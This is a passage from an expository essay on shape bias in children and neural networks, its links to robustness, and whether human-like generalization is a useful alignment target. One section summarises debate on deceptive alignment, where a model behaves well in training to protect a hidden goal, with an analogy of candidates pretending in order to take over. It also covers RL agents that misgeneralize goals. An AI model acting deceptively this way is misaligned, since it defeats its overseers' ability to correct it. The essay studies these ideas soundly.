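| | Shape-bias score (percent) | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered pictures (percent) |
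|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 0.43 | 72 |
| ViT-22B | 87 | 0.26 | 80 |
| Imagen | 99 | 0.31 | 71 |
| OpenCLIP | 60 | 0.28 | 78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk | 91 | 0.35 | 75 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 96 | 0.37 | 72 |

ViT-22B has a much higher shape-bias score than OpenCLIP, but its mistakes are slightly less like people's. Imagen's shape-bias score is higher than people's, but its error consistency with people is well below the level people show with each other. A network can therefore choose shape about as often as people do and still get different pictures wrong than they do.

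Blurring the pictures halved the gap between people and Imagen, previously the best model. Wolff and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a brief glimpse. In a fifth of a second, the eye and the early stages of vision pass on mainly coarse detail, while a network receives everything. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on this benchmark, which could exaggerate the improvement. But a filter based on earlier measurements of human contrast sensitivity worked almost as well (κ = 0.365), so the choice of blur probably explains little of the improvement.

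If this explanation is right, part of the difference between people and networks on cue-conflict images comes from what each could see, not from how they generalize. It can't explain the shape bias in word learning, though, because a child with a fuzzy dax on the table has plenty of time to notice the fuzz and usually still extends the word by shape.

A network that never made a mistake would have an error consistency (κ) of 0, because it would agree with a person exactly as often as chance predicts. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest κ any classifier could reach on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 percent. Beyond a certain point, developers have to choose between a more accurate network and one that makes human mistakes.

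### Whether a preference for shape makes networks more robust

Geirhos and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 on stylized pictures made it more accurate on every kind of damaged picture they tried except blurred ones. They attributed this to the network's reliance on shape, which is plausible because noise or bad weather can spoil the look of a surface while leaving an object's outline recognizable. But stylized pictures are also more varied than ordinary ones, and the variety could help by itself.

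Mummadi and colleagues separated these two explanations. They trained networks on ordinary photographs from 20 categories, adding different kinds of artificial picture, such as edge drawings, which have outlines but no texture. All the networks were about 87 percent accurate on undamaged photographs. They then tested the networks on 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and frost, and on 100 cue-conflict images. The shape-bias scores in the table are calculated from the numbers of shape and texture answers.

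| Pictures added in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score (percent) | Accuracy on damaged pictures (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Stylized edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Adding edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly worse on damaged pictures. The network that did best on damaged pictures gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness came from the variety of styles, and that the preference for shape was mostly a byproduct. The networks rank differently by number of shape answers than by shape score, but by either measure, adding edge drawings increased the preference for shape without making the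 network more robust.

Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a link between shape bias and accuracy across 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. On ordinary photographs, the networks with higher shape-bias scores were less accurate. On damaged pictures, shape bias had no consistent relationship with accuracy. Among networks without adversarial training, those that favored shape were somewhat better at recognizing sketches, cartoons and similar pictures, which lack the usual textures. Among networks with adversarial training, those that scored around 50 percent, and so used shape and texture about equally, did best on such pictures.

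These correlations depend on the disputed shape-bias score. Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity to shape and to texture separately in 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that accuracy on ordinary photographs rose with each. This suggests that networks benefit from getting better at using both cues, which a score that rewards one at the expense of the other will not show.

Whether shape or texture is the more useful cue also depends on how an image is damaged. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) trained one network to rely more on shape and another to rely more on texture. They replaced half of the first network's training pictures with versions that emphasized outlines, and half of the second's with versions cut into shuffled pieces. The shape network was more accurate on average, at 45.6 percent against 41.3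 percent, and on pictures with snow, at 40 percent against 28 percent. But the texture network did better on all four kinds of blur and on pictures with stretched and warped outlines. With zoom blur, for example, it was right 51 percent of the time and the shape network 44 percent.

Whether shape or texture worked better also depended on the kind of object. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on pictures of 64 categories of animals and 64 of artifacts, altered to keep mainly shape or mainly texture. With undamaged pictures, texture was better for distinguishing animals (74 percent correct, against 69 percent for shape), and shape was better for artifacts (71 percent, against 62 percent for texture). Damaging the pictures did not reverse either result.

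The infant diet brought some of the largest gains in robustness. With severe noise, blur or bad weather, Lu and colleagues' networks were about twice as accurate as networks with standard training. They also resisted deliberate attacks better, with 39 percent accuracy instead of 11 percent under one strong attack. This doesn't settle whether favoring shape makes networks robust, because the diet also gave them practice with poor pictures. Imitating contrast sensitivity contributed most to both the shape preference and the robustness, which one would expect whether the preference caused the robustness or the training caused each separately. An engineer who only wants a robust network can use the method without knowing which is true, but the answer matters a great deal to someone asking whether a human-like preference is useful in itself.

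### Matching people in more than one condition

A network's shape-bias score can rise even when the network gets worse. Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several networks' numbers from 32 bits to as few as 2, which makes networks smaller but also damages them. As precision fell, the networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs and less sensitive to both shape and texture. Yet their preference for shape on cue-conflict images, the usual measure of humanlike shape bias, increased.

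Training on stylized pictures greatly raises the cue-conflict score, but gains on other tests of shape can be much smaller. Lu and colleagues used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene together form a hidden shape that people recognize easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7 percent of pictures, and training on stylized pictures raised this only to 14.3 percent. The strongest version of the infant diet reached 36.2 percent, better than all the other models they tested, including GPT-4o at 15.2 percent. This is good evidence that the diet's effect extends beyond the cue-conflict score, although the network still missed almost two thirds of the shapes.

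People do not always generalize by shape, so a network that passed every test of shape might still not generalize as they do. Children go by material for substances and partly by texture for objects with eyes. Standard networks also treat kinds of things differently to some extent. Qiu and colleagues found that a network trained on ordinary pictures chose texture over shape about 79 percent of the time for animals and 60 percent for artifacts. People use texture far less than this, but children also rely on it more for animals than for artifacts. Stylized training makes texture uninformative for every category, so it could raise a network's overall shape score while erasing the difference between animals and artifacts.

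Training can also teach a network when to use each property. Colunga and Smith's small network learned this for solid and non-solid things, but it received the properties as ready-made codes, while a network that learns from photographs must first work them out from the picture. Researchers could test networks with high shape-bias scores on Soja and colleagues' task, using pictures of unfamiliar solid objects and of substances such as hand cream. When shown a substance, a network that had learned only to ignore texture would choose the pile of the same shape, whereas a two-year-old would usually choose the pile of the same substance.

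## Is human-like generalization a meaningful alignment target?

A network that generalized new nouns as two-year-olds do, by shape for solid objects such as plumbing fixtures and by substance for nonsolid substances such as hand cream, would be a good model of how children extend nouns, but it would not necessarily be safer or more useful. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and some researchers hope that systems with human inductive biases would be easier to align. Whether they are right depends on what human-like generalization is supposed to achieve, and on several steps that link how a system names a new object to how it acts on someone's values.

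### Likeness, endorsement and predictability

So far, human-like generalization has meant extending the same examples to the same new cases as people do. This aim can be called *likeness*. A developer might instead want *endorsement*, meaning that people would approve of the system's choices after thinking them over, or *predictability*, meaning that people can tell in advance what the system will choose.

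These aims can conflict. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) consider a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Many people roll through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop. A car that did the same would behave like human drivers, but many of those drivers would presumably say on reflection that it ought to stop. A car that waited exactly five seconds at every sign would be very predictable, though nobody drives that way.

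Imitation can also get better on average while the driving gets worse. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a hazard. If a change in training lowers the car's imitation error by 0.01 in routine driving but raises it by 10 in hazards, the average error still falls by about 0.009, so the car is more like a human driver by this measure even though it is more likely to crash.

Endorsement is closer to what most people want from an AI system, but it is harder to define. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner raised this in a comment on Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022). Steiner wanted an AI to make some decisions "the way I want them made, not the way I actually make them", but also pointed out that different ways of working out what a person would want may give different answers. Researchers can at least test likeness by comparing a model's answers with what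 people did.

A learner can be predictable without generalizing as people do. Gable, the Border Collie, generalized quite unlike a child, but anyone who knew that he went by size could have predicted his choices. Similarity to people makes prediction easier, because people can ask themselves what they would do, but partial similarity can mislead them. The vision-language models that Tür and colleagues tested mostly ranked changed objects as people did, but kept applying a name long after people had stopped. A user who assumed that these models used names as people do would have been wrong about the cases near the boundary of a name's use.

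Shape-bias benchmarks measure only how closely a model's generalizations resemble those of humans. To measure how well people can predict a model's choices, researchers would have to show participants its training examples, ask them what it will choose next, and count how often their predictions are right.

### An argument for likeness

The case for likeness as an alignment target can be set out as four premises:

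Premise 1: Training examples leave the intended behavior open.

Premise 2: People who give examples rely on biases that they share with other people.

Premise 3: A learner with those biases would fill the gap as the people intended.

Premise 4: Likeness in naming objects carries over to goals and values.

If all four premises are true, giving AI systems a human-like shape bias should help them acquire the goals and values that people mean to teach. Premises 1 to 3 could be true without premise 4. In that case, human biases about values would be worth copying, but a system's shape bias would be a poor indicator of whether it had them.

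### Do training examples leave the intended behavior open?

The best evidence for this premise comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for reaching a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes. They then tested it in new mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

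Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent still moves through mazes competently, but toward something other than the intended goal. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on what its designers intended. If they wanted it to find yellow things rather than lines, it succeeded, and an agent with a child's shape bias would have failed.

More training of the same sort would not have helped. For a learner that weighs two rules by their probability,

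P(shape rule given examples) / P(color rule given examples) = [P(examples given shape rule) / P(examples given color rule)] × [P(shape rule) / P(color rule)]

The goal in every training maze was both yellow and a line, so both rules fit every example equally well and the term in the first brackets is 1. Even after a million mazes, the learner's relative confidence in the two rules would be the same as at the start, so its inductive bias has to determine which one it follows.

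A network may also learn rules that no person would think of. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out what the original agent had learned. They noticed that the software shrank each picture so much that lines became invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent might have gone to the gem partly because the gem was more often visible. When they trained 100 new agents in a simpler maze that avoided this problem, most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference.

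When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents now went to the line, while others still went to the gem. The agents had the same design and training procedure and differed only in their random seeds, which also determined which mazes they saw.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the difference to how networks receive color. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that relied on the red grid would go to the yellow gem, because a green line does not appear in that grid. An agent that relied on the green grid could detect both objects and would tend to go to the line. The researchers then trained another 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds. The strength of these agents' preference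 for a green line over a red one accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Much of what looked like a preference between color and shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of grid.

Rare exceptions are another difficulty. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed. Only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a handful of agents would almost certainly not have seen one like it. The mazes were tiny and used pure colors, and the researchers caution that the explanation may not apply to richer pictures. However, they also cite work on larger models in which changing the seed altered behavior in new situations but not test performance.

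In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. The researchers then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. Agents that had learned one goal tended to go to objects of the same shape more than to objects of the same color, although this varied with the feature. A cross had the strongest influence and the color black the weakest.

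This is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found, even though both teams used convolutional networks in mazes. The objects, colors, backgrounds and picture sizes all differed, and any of these could matter. Together the studies strongly support the premise that examples leave the goal open. They are also a reason not to say that neural networks, or even convolutional ones, "prefer" color or shape in general. In his talk, Hubinger says that a network trained to separate blue things of one shape from red things of another always generalizes by color, but these later results show otherwise.

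### Can better examples close the gap?

One objection is that developers can remove this ambiguity from the training data. If a few training mazes had contained a red line that brought a reward and a yellow gem that did not, the color rule would have failed and training would have discouraged it.

Langosco and colleagues tested this remedy in a video game called CoinRun, where the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this error, and more variation reduced it further. These examples helped by separating the coin from its usual position, and the agent didn't need a human-like bias.

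But a few contrary examples do not always work as well. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. A rule that is nearly always right may earn so much reward that training does little to replace it.

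The designers must also think of the right variation. Varying a coin's position is easy once someone has noticed that position might matter, but before Ramanauskas and Şimşek's study, few designers would have thought to vary which grid of numbers a line appears in.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a more systematic remedy. Instead of one training objective, developers would write many separate requirements, each with its own situations and its own acceptable level of error. For a car, one requirement might cover routine driving and another might cover hazards. The system should minimize

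P(average error on a requirement > acceptable error for that requirement)

for requirements drawn at random from a large collection. Once the car imitates routine driving well enough, imitating it even better earns nothing, so it cannot make up for failures in hazards. Developers would keep some requirements out of training and use them to check whether the system has learned more than the rules it practiced.

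This check can be rigorous, but it requires a lot of data. Suppose developers score each violation by the square of the excess error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and want to estimate how much worse the system does on requirements in general than on those it trained on, to within 0.1 and with 95 percent confidence. With the simplest method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyze, they would need 3,506 new requirements with ten examples each, plus an equal number of examples from the old requirements. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of requirement in the collection. If none of them concern hazards, success on the rest would not show that the car handles hazards safely.

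So better examples can close particular gaps, often with little effort, but people have to notice the gaps first. People miss many gaps because everyone involved would fill them in the same way.

### Do people share the biases behind their examples?

People seem to leave out what others will fill in. A parent who points at a cup and says "cup" doesn't add that the word has nothing to do with the cup's color, and the child rarely needs to be told. Adults also read meaning into someone's choice of examples, as they did with the three Dalmatians in the experiments that Vera reanalyzed. This works only if speaker and listener have similar ideas about which categories are likely and what makes a good example.

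How much people agree depends on the task as well as on their culture. With simple solid objects, the English-speaking four-year-olds in Imai and Gentner's study went by shape 91 percent of the time. If each answer were an independent draw, two of them would agree about 84 percent of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' Boston children were more divided (60 percent shape, 33 percent material, 7 percent color), so two of them picked at random would agree only about 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if both were guessing. A learner could match this group's average exactly and still disagree with any particular child about half the time.

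Another weakness of the premise is that much of what AI systems learn from was never meant to teach them anything. Someone teaching a child the word "dax" chooses an object to show what it means. The photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet were not trying to show what makes a cat a cat, and an automatic reward in a maze reflects only the assumptions of the person who programmed it. Human biases can help a learner work out what a human teacher had in mind, but they are less obviously useful when nobody was teaching.

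The premise is most plausible when a person deliberately gives a learner a few examples or corrections, as users do when they tell an assistant what they like. Researchers have also tested the link between human-like representations and human values most directly in this situation.

### Would a human-like learner fill the gap as intended?

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) imagine a robot assistant that learns one person's values from feedback. If the person scolds it for stealing candy, it should also avoid worse acts it has not yet tried. To do this, it must represent those acts as similar to stealing candy, as the person does.

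They first worked out how much a different sense of similarity should matter. Suppose a learner knows the moral scores of two acts and has to predict the score of a third. In the simplest version of their analysis, the new act is equally similar to both known acts, and the prediction is

predicted score = *c* (*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *s*)

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the known scores, *c* is the similarity between the new act and each known act, and *s* is the similarity between the two known acts.

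Suppose the two known acts score −2 and −1 on a scale from −3 (very bad) to 3 (very good). If the person's similarity between the new act and the known ones is *c* = 0.6, and between the two known acts is *s* = 0.5, a learner that shares these similarities predicts −1.2 for the new act. A learner that sees the new act as almost unrelated to the others, with *c* = 0.1, predicts −0.2, so it treats a fairly bad act as nearly harmless. If the learner instead misjudges *s* by the same amount, with *s* = 0, it predicts −1.8, an error of 0.6 rather than 1.0. Wynn and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that errors grow as the learner's similarities diverge from the person's, and that similarities between new and old cases matter more than those among the old cases.

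They then tested learners in a simple task with 50 possible actions, each with a score for how moral it was. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one of ten randomly selected actions, received that action's score with slight noise added, and updated its predictions. The learner's measure of how similar the actions were stayed fixed throughout, so the researchers could see what difference the measure made.

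In the first version, the researchers generated the morality scores themselves and gave the learner similarities that matched them. They then replaced some of the scores used to calculate the similarities with random numbers. This shows less than it might seem to, because actions counted as similar if they were equally moral. The similarities therefore gave the learner much of what it was supposed to learn, and the random numbers removed part of that information.

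The later experiments are better evidence. The researchers wrote descriptions of actions and asked people to judge the actions by ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness, and to say how similar the actions were. They also obtained similarity judgments from several language models. Learners whose similarity judgments were closer to people's learned the values faster, took fewer harmful actions while learning, and did better on actions they had not tried before.

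This fits premise 3 well, but two doubts remain. People judging how similar two actions are may already be considering how wrong each one is, so their judgments may contain some of the values too. The models with the most human-like similarities may also have been the most capable in other ways, and comparing existing models cannot isolate the effect of human-likeness. Wynn and colleagues call human-likeness "helpful (although not sufficient)" and accept that non-human representations may be better for some tasks.

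The learner in this study also received human scores throughout. Its human-like similarities helped it use that feedback but did not replace it. Human-likeness therefore seems to be more an aid to teaching values than an alignment target in itself, since an assistant with human-like similarities needs fewer corrections but still needs people to provide them.

A further objection applies to systems that search for the best option instead of judging the options they meet. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, points out that a function that judges actions correctly on nearly all ordinary inputs may be unsafe as the target of a very large search. Suppose it misjudges one plan in a million. A person who considers ten plans will almost certainly never see an error, but a system that searches a billion will meet about a thousand. If any of these errors makes a terrible plan look better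 than every good one, the system will pick it. Measures of average agreement with people, such as a shape-bias score or a correlation of ratings, give almost no information about errors this rare.

### Does likeness carry over from objects to values?

The premise that human-like generalization is a meaningful alignment target connects the shape bias to alignment, and it has the least evidence behind it. One participant in a training program for alignment researchers argued for it from intuition. The participant suggested that there may be several ways to change a model's bias on a task, and that whether its biases are human-like or machine-like may carry over to how it generalizes on other tasks. The participant was unsure how this would help with alignment, and warned against copying every human bias, since some are prejudices.

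It is reasonable to expect a network that generalizes words as children do to generalize values as people do if the same cause produces both similarities. Children's ability to form overhypotheses could apply to kinds of action as well as kinds of object, so a network that acquired its shape bias by forming them might learn about values in a similar way. But if a network acquired the bias because its training pictures were blurred or repainted, it has learned to rely on shape in pictures, and there is no obvious reason why this should affect what it learns about honesty.

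Even within vision, a network that resembles people on one test often doesn't on another. Training on stylized pictures brings a network close to people on cue-conflict images but helps it little with hidden shapes. If a score doesn't predict performance on another test of shape, it is a poor basis for predictions about values. Many convolutional networks also favor shape over color when they compare pictures of objects, yet in the maze experiments, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained relied on color when it had a goal to reach.

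Language models might generalize about values in human-like ways for a different reason. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed the *persona selection model*, in which a language model learns from text to imitate many characters, most of them human or written by humans, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them to be the assistant. If so, a model that learns to admit its mistakes would also become more honest in other ways, because people and characters who admit their mistakes tend to be honest in general.

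If this is right, a developer could often predict how training will generalize by asking what sort of person would behave that way. But the model's likeness to people would come from text about them rather than from a bias about objects, so a model could have it and still apply "dax" to the wrong objects. The likeness also does not ensure good values, because human writing includes many villains and fictional AIs that turn on their makers.

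Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from the document that Anthropic uses to describe how its models should behave. They then trained open models from two families, Olmo and Qwen, on one value at a time, and tested each trained model in scenarios where two values called for different actions. For each pair of values, they calculated

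*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if *a*′ ≥ *a*, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* otherwise

where *a* is how well the model followed the second value before it was trained on the first, and *a*′ is how well it did afterward. If *a* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, *G* is 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap. If *a* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, *G* is −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict *G* from how similar the two values were. When they measured similarity from the values' written descriptions, its correlation with *G* was only 0.05. When they measured it from the models' internal responses while the models applied the values, the best methods reached 0.45. No similarity measure could have done better than about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect another more than the reverse.

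A developer therefore cannot safely assume that values with similar descriptions will strengthen each other. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. But the description-based prediction came from a program that compares sentences, not from people. People might have predicted the effects better by thinking about what sort of character holds a value, as the persona selection model suggests. Liu and colleagues did not test this, so their results show that value training has surprising effects, but not whether those effects differ from the effects in humans.

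None of the studies described here tested premise 4 directly. To do so, researchers could train several versions of a vision-language model that differ in how they extend new nouns but are otherwise equally capable. They could then teach each version the same value from the same few examples and check whether the versions that extend new nouns as people do also apply the value as people do.

### Predictability without likeness

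Brown and Young's maze agents show that researchers can predict how a learner generalizes even if it is not much like a person. They first checked whether the agents' choices were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores two points more than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 88 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

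The agents' preferences could also depend on the order in which they learned their goals. Agents that learned two goals in turn continued to value features of the first, even if those features were irrelevant to the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. For example, an agent that learned to reach red crosses and then red rings would value rings less than if its first goal had not been red.

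Brown and Young reproduced these effects with a simple model that represents an agent's values as a few numbers. At each stage of training, the model adjusts the numbers in whatever direction would earn more reward. Once the agent goes to red things, it can gain little by learning to value rings, so the number for rings barely changes. The model used only each agent's training history and predicted the agent's choices between new pairs of objects well, including for kinds of training that the researchers had not used to fit the model.

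These agents navigated small mazes with a dozen possible goals, and frontier AI systems go through far more varied training. But the approach only requires the learner to be regular enough to model, not human-like. Liu and colleagues found some regularity in language models too. Which values the models represented as similar correlated at least 0.75 between any Olmo model and any Qwen model. If models from different developers resemble each other this much, researchers may be able to learn how models in general extend values, whether or not people extend them the same way.

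### Whether scale or shared simplicity is enough

Alignment researchers have argued about human-like biases most directly on the internet forum LessWrong, where Davis published *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Davis starts from a 2018 disagreement between alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks to learn boundaries with "weird squiggles", where ordinary-looking inputs get the wrong answer, and thought more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano thought a large enough network with enough data, trained on deliberately misleading inputs, would probably resist such inputs. Davis leans cautiously toward Christiano, citing a later experiment in which small changes designed to fool specially trained networks also changed what people saw.

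One commenter argued that networks put too much weight on fine detail, which suggests that their inductive bias differs from ours, and that this difference might lead the first very powerful AI systems to learn the wrong values. Another commenter replied that the problem goes away at scale, citing ViT-22B's high shape-bias score. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* presents that score as closer alignment with human perception.

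The first commenter replied that the improvement might come from researchers deliberately working on shape bias and not from scale alone. The commenter added that even if scale did close the gap, it had taken a decade or two, so a similar problem with values might be solved only after the first powerful systems had been built. Later results support some of this caution. ViT-22B's mistakes are no more like people's than those of a model with a much lower shape-bias score, so scale has narrowed the gap in shape bias without making the model see as people do.

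The second commenter also argued that people's eyes and brains generalize poorly to truly unfamiliar situations too, and that people cope by experimenting, reflecting, and telling each other what they have learned. If so, perceptual biases do not explain how people judge new moral situations. This favors aiming for generalizations that people would endorse over ones that resemble their own, because reflection can overrule a first impression. It also makes a model's shape bias, or lack of one, less relevant to its values.

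In a separate exchange under Hubinger's talk, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued that the texture preference comes mainly from training data, especially heavy cropping. Hubinger replied that what a network learns always depends on both the data and the bias. He thought people and networks must share much of their bias, because both generalize well and anything that generalizes well has to favor simple explanations. But he argued that even if they shared 99 percent of their biases, the shared part would be this general preference for simplicity, which does not make a system aligned.

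Hubinger's reason is that a simple explanation of good behavior need not involve good goals. A *deceptively aligned* model behaves well in training to protect some other goal, which it expects its developers to change if it misbehaves. A model that sincerely shares the developers' goal would behave the same way in training, so the training examples can't be used to distinguish the two. Hubinger thinks simplicity favors the deceptive model because it can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while the sincere model needs exactly the right goal, which may be complicated.

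In another comment, the machine-learning researcher Robert Kirk questioned that step. To fool its developers, a deceptive model must also represent what they want. If that representation is already somewhere in the model, a sincere model could use it as its goal with little added complexity. On this view, simplicity favors deception much less than Hubinger thinks, and perhaps not at all. Neither argument depends on whether the model has a human-like shape bias.

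The talk borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some only want to please, and some are pretending so that they can take over. All of them are human and presumably learned their first nouns with a shape bias, so people can share that bias and still have very different motives.

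## Where human-like generalization would be a fault

Generalizing by shape works well for cups and chairs, but a system that judged skin lesions mainly by shape might miss other features that matter for diagnosis. People also generalize badly in some cases. They draw firm conclusions about strangers from a group label, and their moral choices can depend on whether harm comes from acting or from failing to act. Copying people may be a mistake in any of these cases, but for different reasons. A tendency can suit one kind of data and not another, produce false beliefs, or be accurate about a group but unfair to one of its members.

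### Pictures of skin, tissue and farmland

Even among everyday categories, shape is not always the best guide. When Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from pictures in all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture for 88 percent of the categories. The categories for which it relied unusually little on local shape included zebras, stone walls, spider's webs and guacamole.

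Their second experiment used the same method on other kinds of picture. They trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial pictures. Guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer categories, so this time the researchers subtracted chance from both accuracies:

relative accuracy = (accuracy on altered pictures − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

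For example, if there are two categories and a network's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent, its relative accuracy is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.5, which means it has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

The networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those for medical images depended more on color than the others did, and those for satellite pictures depended more on texture. This makes sense, since a field or a residential area has a typical pattern but no typical outline. Among the medical collections, smoothing away texture did moderate harm with tissue slides and blood cells but little with retinas and skin. Removing color did substantial harm in most of them, though not with chest X-rays, which are already grayscale.

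All these networks had the same design, so the differences must come mainly from the pictures and the categories. But the size of the differences is uncertain, because the same filter may remove more useful information from a picture of farmland than from a picture of a cup. The experiment also shows what the networks used, which may differ from what a good doctor would use. The network for skin conditions classified 79 percent of all pictures correctly, but its average accuracy across conditions was only 54 percent, so it must have done badly on some of the rarer conditions.

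### Pushing a skin classifier toward shape

In *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) tested whether a preference for shape helps networks classify magnified pictures of moles, cancers and other skin lesions. With each of two collections, one small and one large, they trained networks on a simple task, telling melanoma from ordinary moles, and on a harder one, telling several conditions apart.

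They first trained networks on pictures that contained only one cue. They scrambled the pixels to leave only color, reduced the lesion to a plain silhouette to leave only shape, and turned the picture into a sketch and rearranged its pieces to leave only texture. Color was the most useful single cue in both collections, followed by shape in the small collection and texture in the large one. But color was not indispensable, since networks that had both shape and texture did better without it than this ranking would suggest.

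The researchers then tried a training method that encourages networks to rely on shape. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns:

*F* = *A* · e^(*iP*)

Here the amplitude *A* is the strength of each wave, and the phase *P* determines where its light and dark bands fall. Phase carries most of the information about edges, including outlines, and amplitude carries most of it about color. The method combines the phase of one training picture with the amplitude of another and keeps the label of the picture that supplied the phase. A network trained this way learns that amplitude is a poor guide to the label. Lucieri and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the label of the picture that supplied the amplitude. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered pictures.

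| Pictures | Standard training | Label follows phase | Label follows amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or mole, small collection | 82.0 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| Melanoma or mole, large collection | 88.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Several conditions, small collection | 69.1 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| Several conditions, large collection | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| Varied ImageNet photographs | 97.8 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet photographs of dogs | 92.5 | 91.5 | 91.9 |

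The push toward shape lowered accuracy on three of the four skin tasks, but only two of these drops were statistically significant even at a lenient threshold (*p* < 0.1). One of the two, for melanoma in the small collection, amounts to about four of the 273 test pictures. The method also slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the tasks with several conditions, the reverse method lowered accuracy too, so some of the harm may come from the mixing of pictures itself. The reverse method reliably improved accuracy on only one task.

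Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the usual argument for a shape bias does not apply to skin lesions. Their results support the more cautious claim that this push toward shape did not reliably help and probably did some harm. Phase also carries fine edges that belong to texture, so the method does not test shape alone.

Shape still matters in diagnosis, but a doctor also needs color and texture. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) lists irregular, poorly defined borders among the signs of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, along with pink, red, brown or black coloring and a waxy or scaly surface. Children's preference for shape is a good rule for naming solid objects, neither inaccurate nor unfair, but it is not enough for diagnosing lesions, which are a different kind of thing.

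The features a network learns to use are not a safe standard either. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* warns that the way people collected and labeled these pictures created accidental associations that models can exploit. In some experiments, models still classified lesions well from pictures altered to contain no information about the lesion itself. A network that relies mainly on color might therefore be detecting a sign of disease or only a trace of how a clinic takes its photographs.

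### What a name suggests about a person

The human default for generalizing about skin lesions comes from a different kind of task. But a default can be at fault even in the task where people use it, as when they generalize about groups of people.

A name often leads children to look past appearances. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) describes a task in which children learn one fact about a flamingo and another about a bat, then decide which fact is true of a blackbird that looks more like the bat. By age four or five, they tend to choose the flamingo's fact, because the flamingo and the blackbird are both birds. This is a sensible inference about animals, and a learner that went only by looks would get it wrong.

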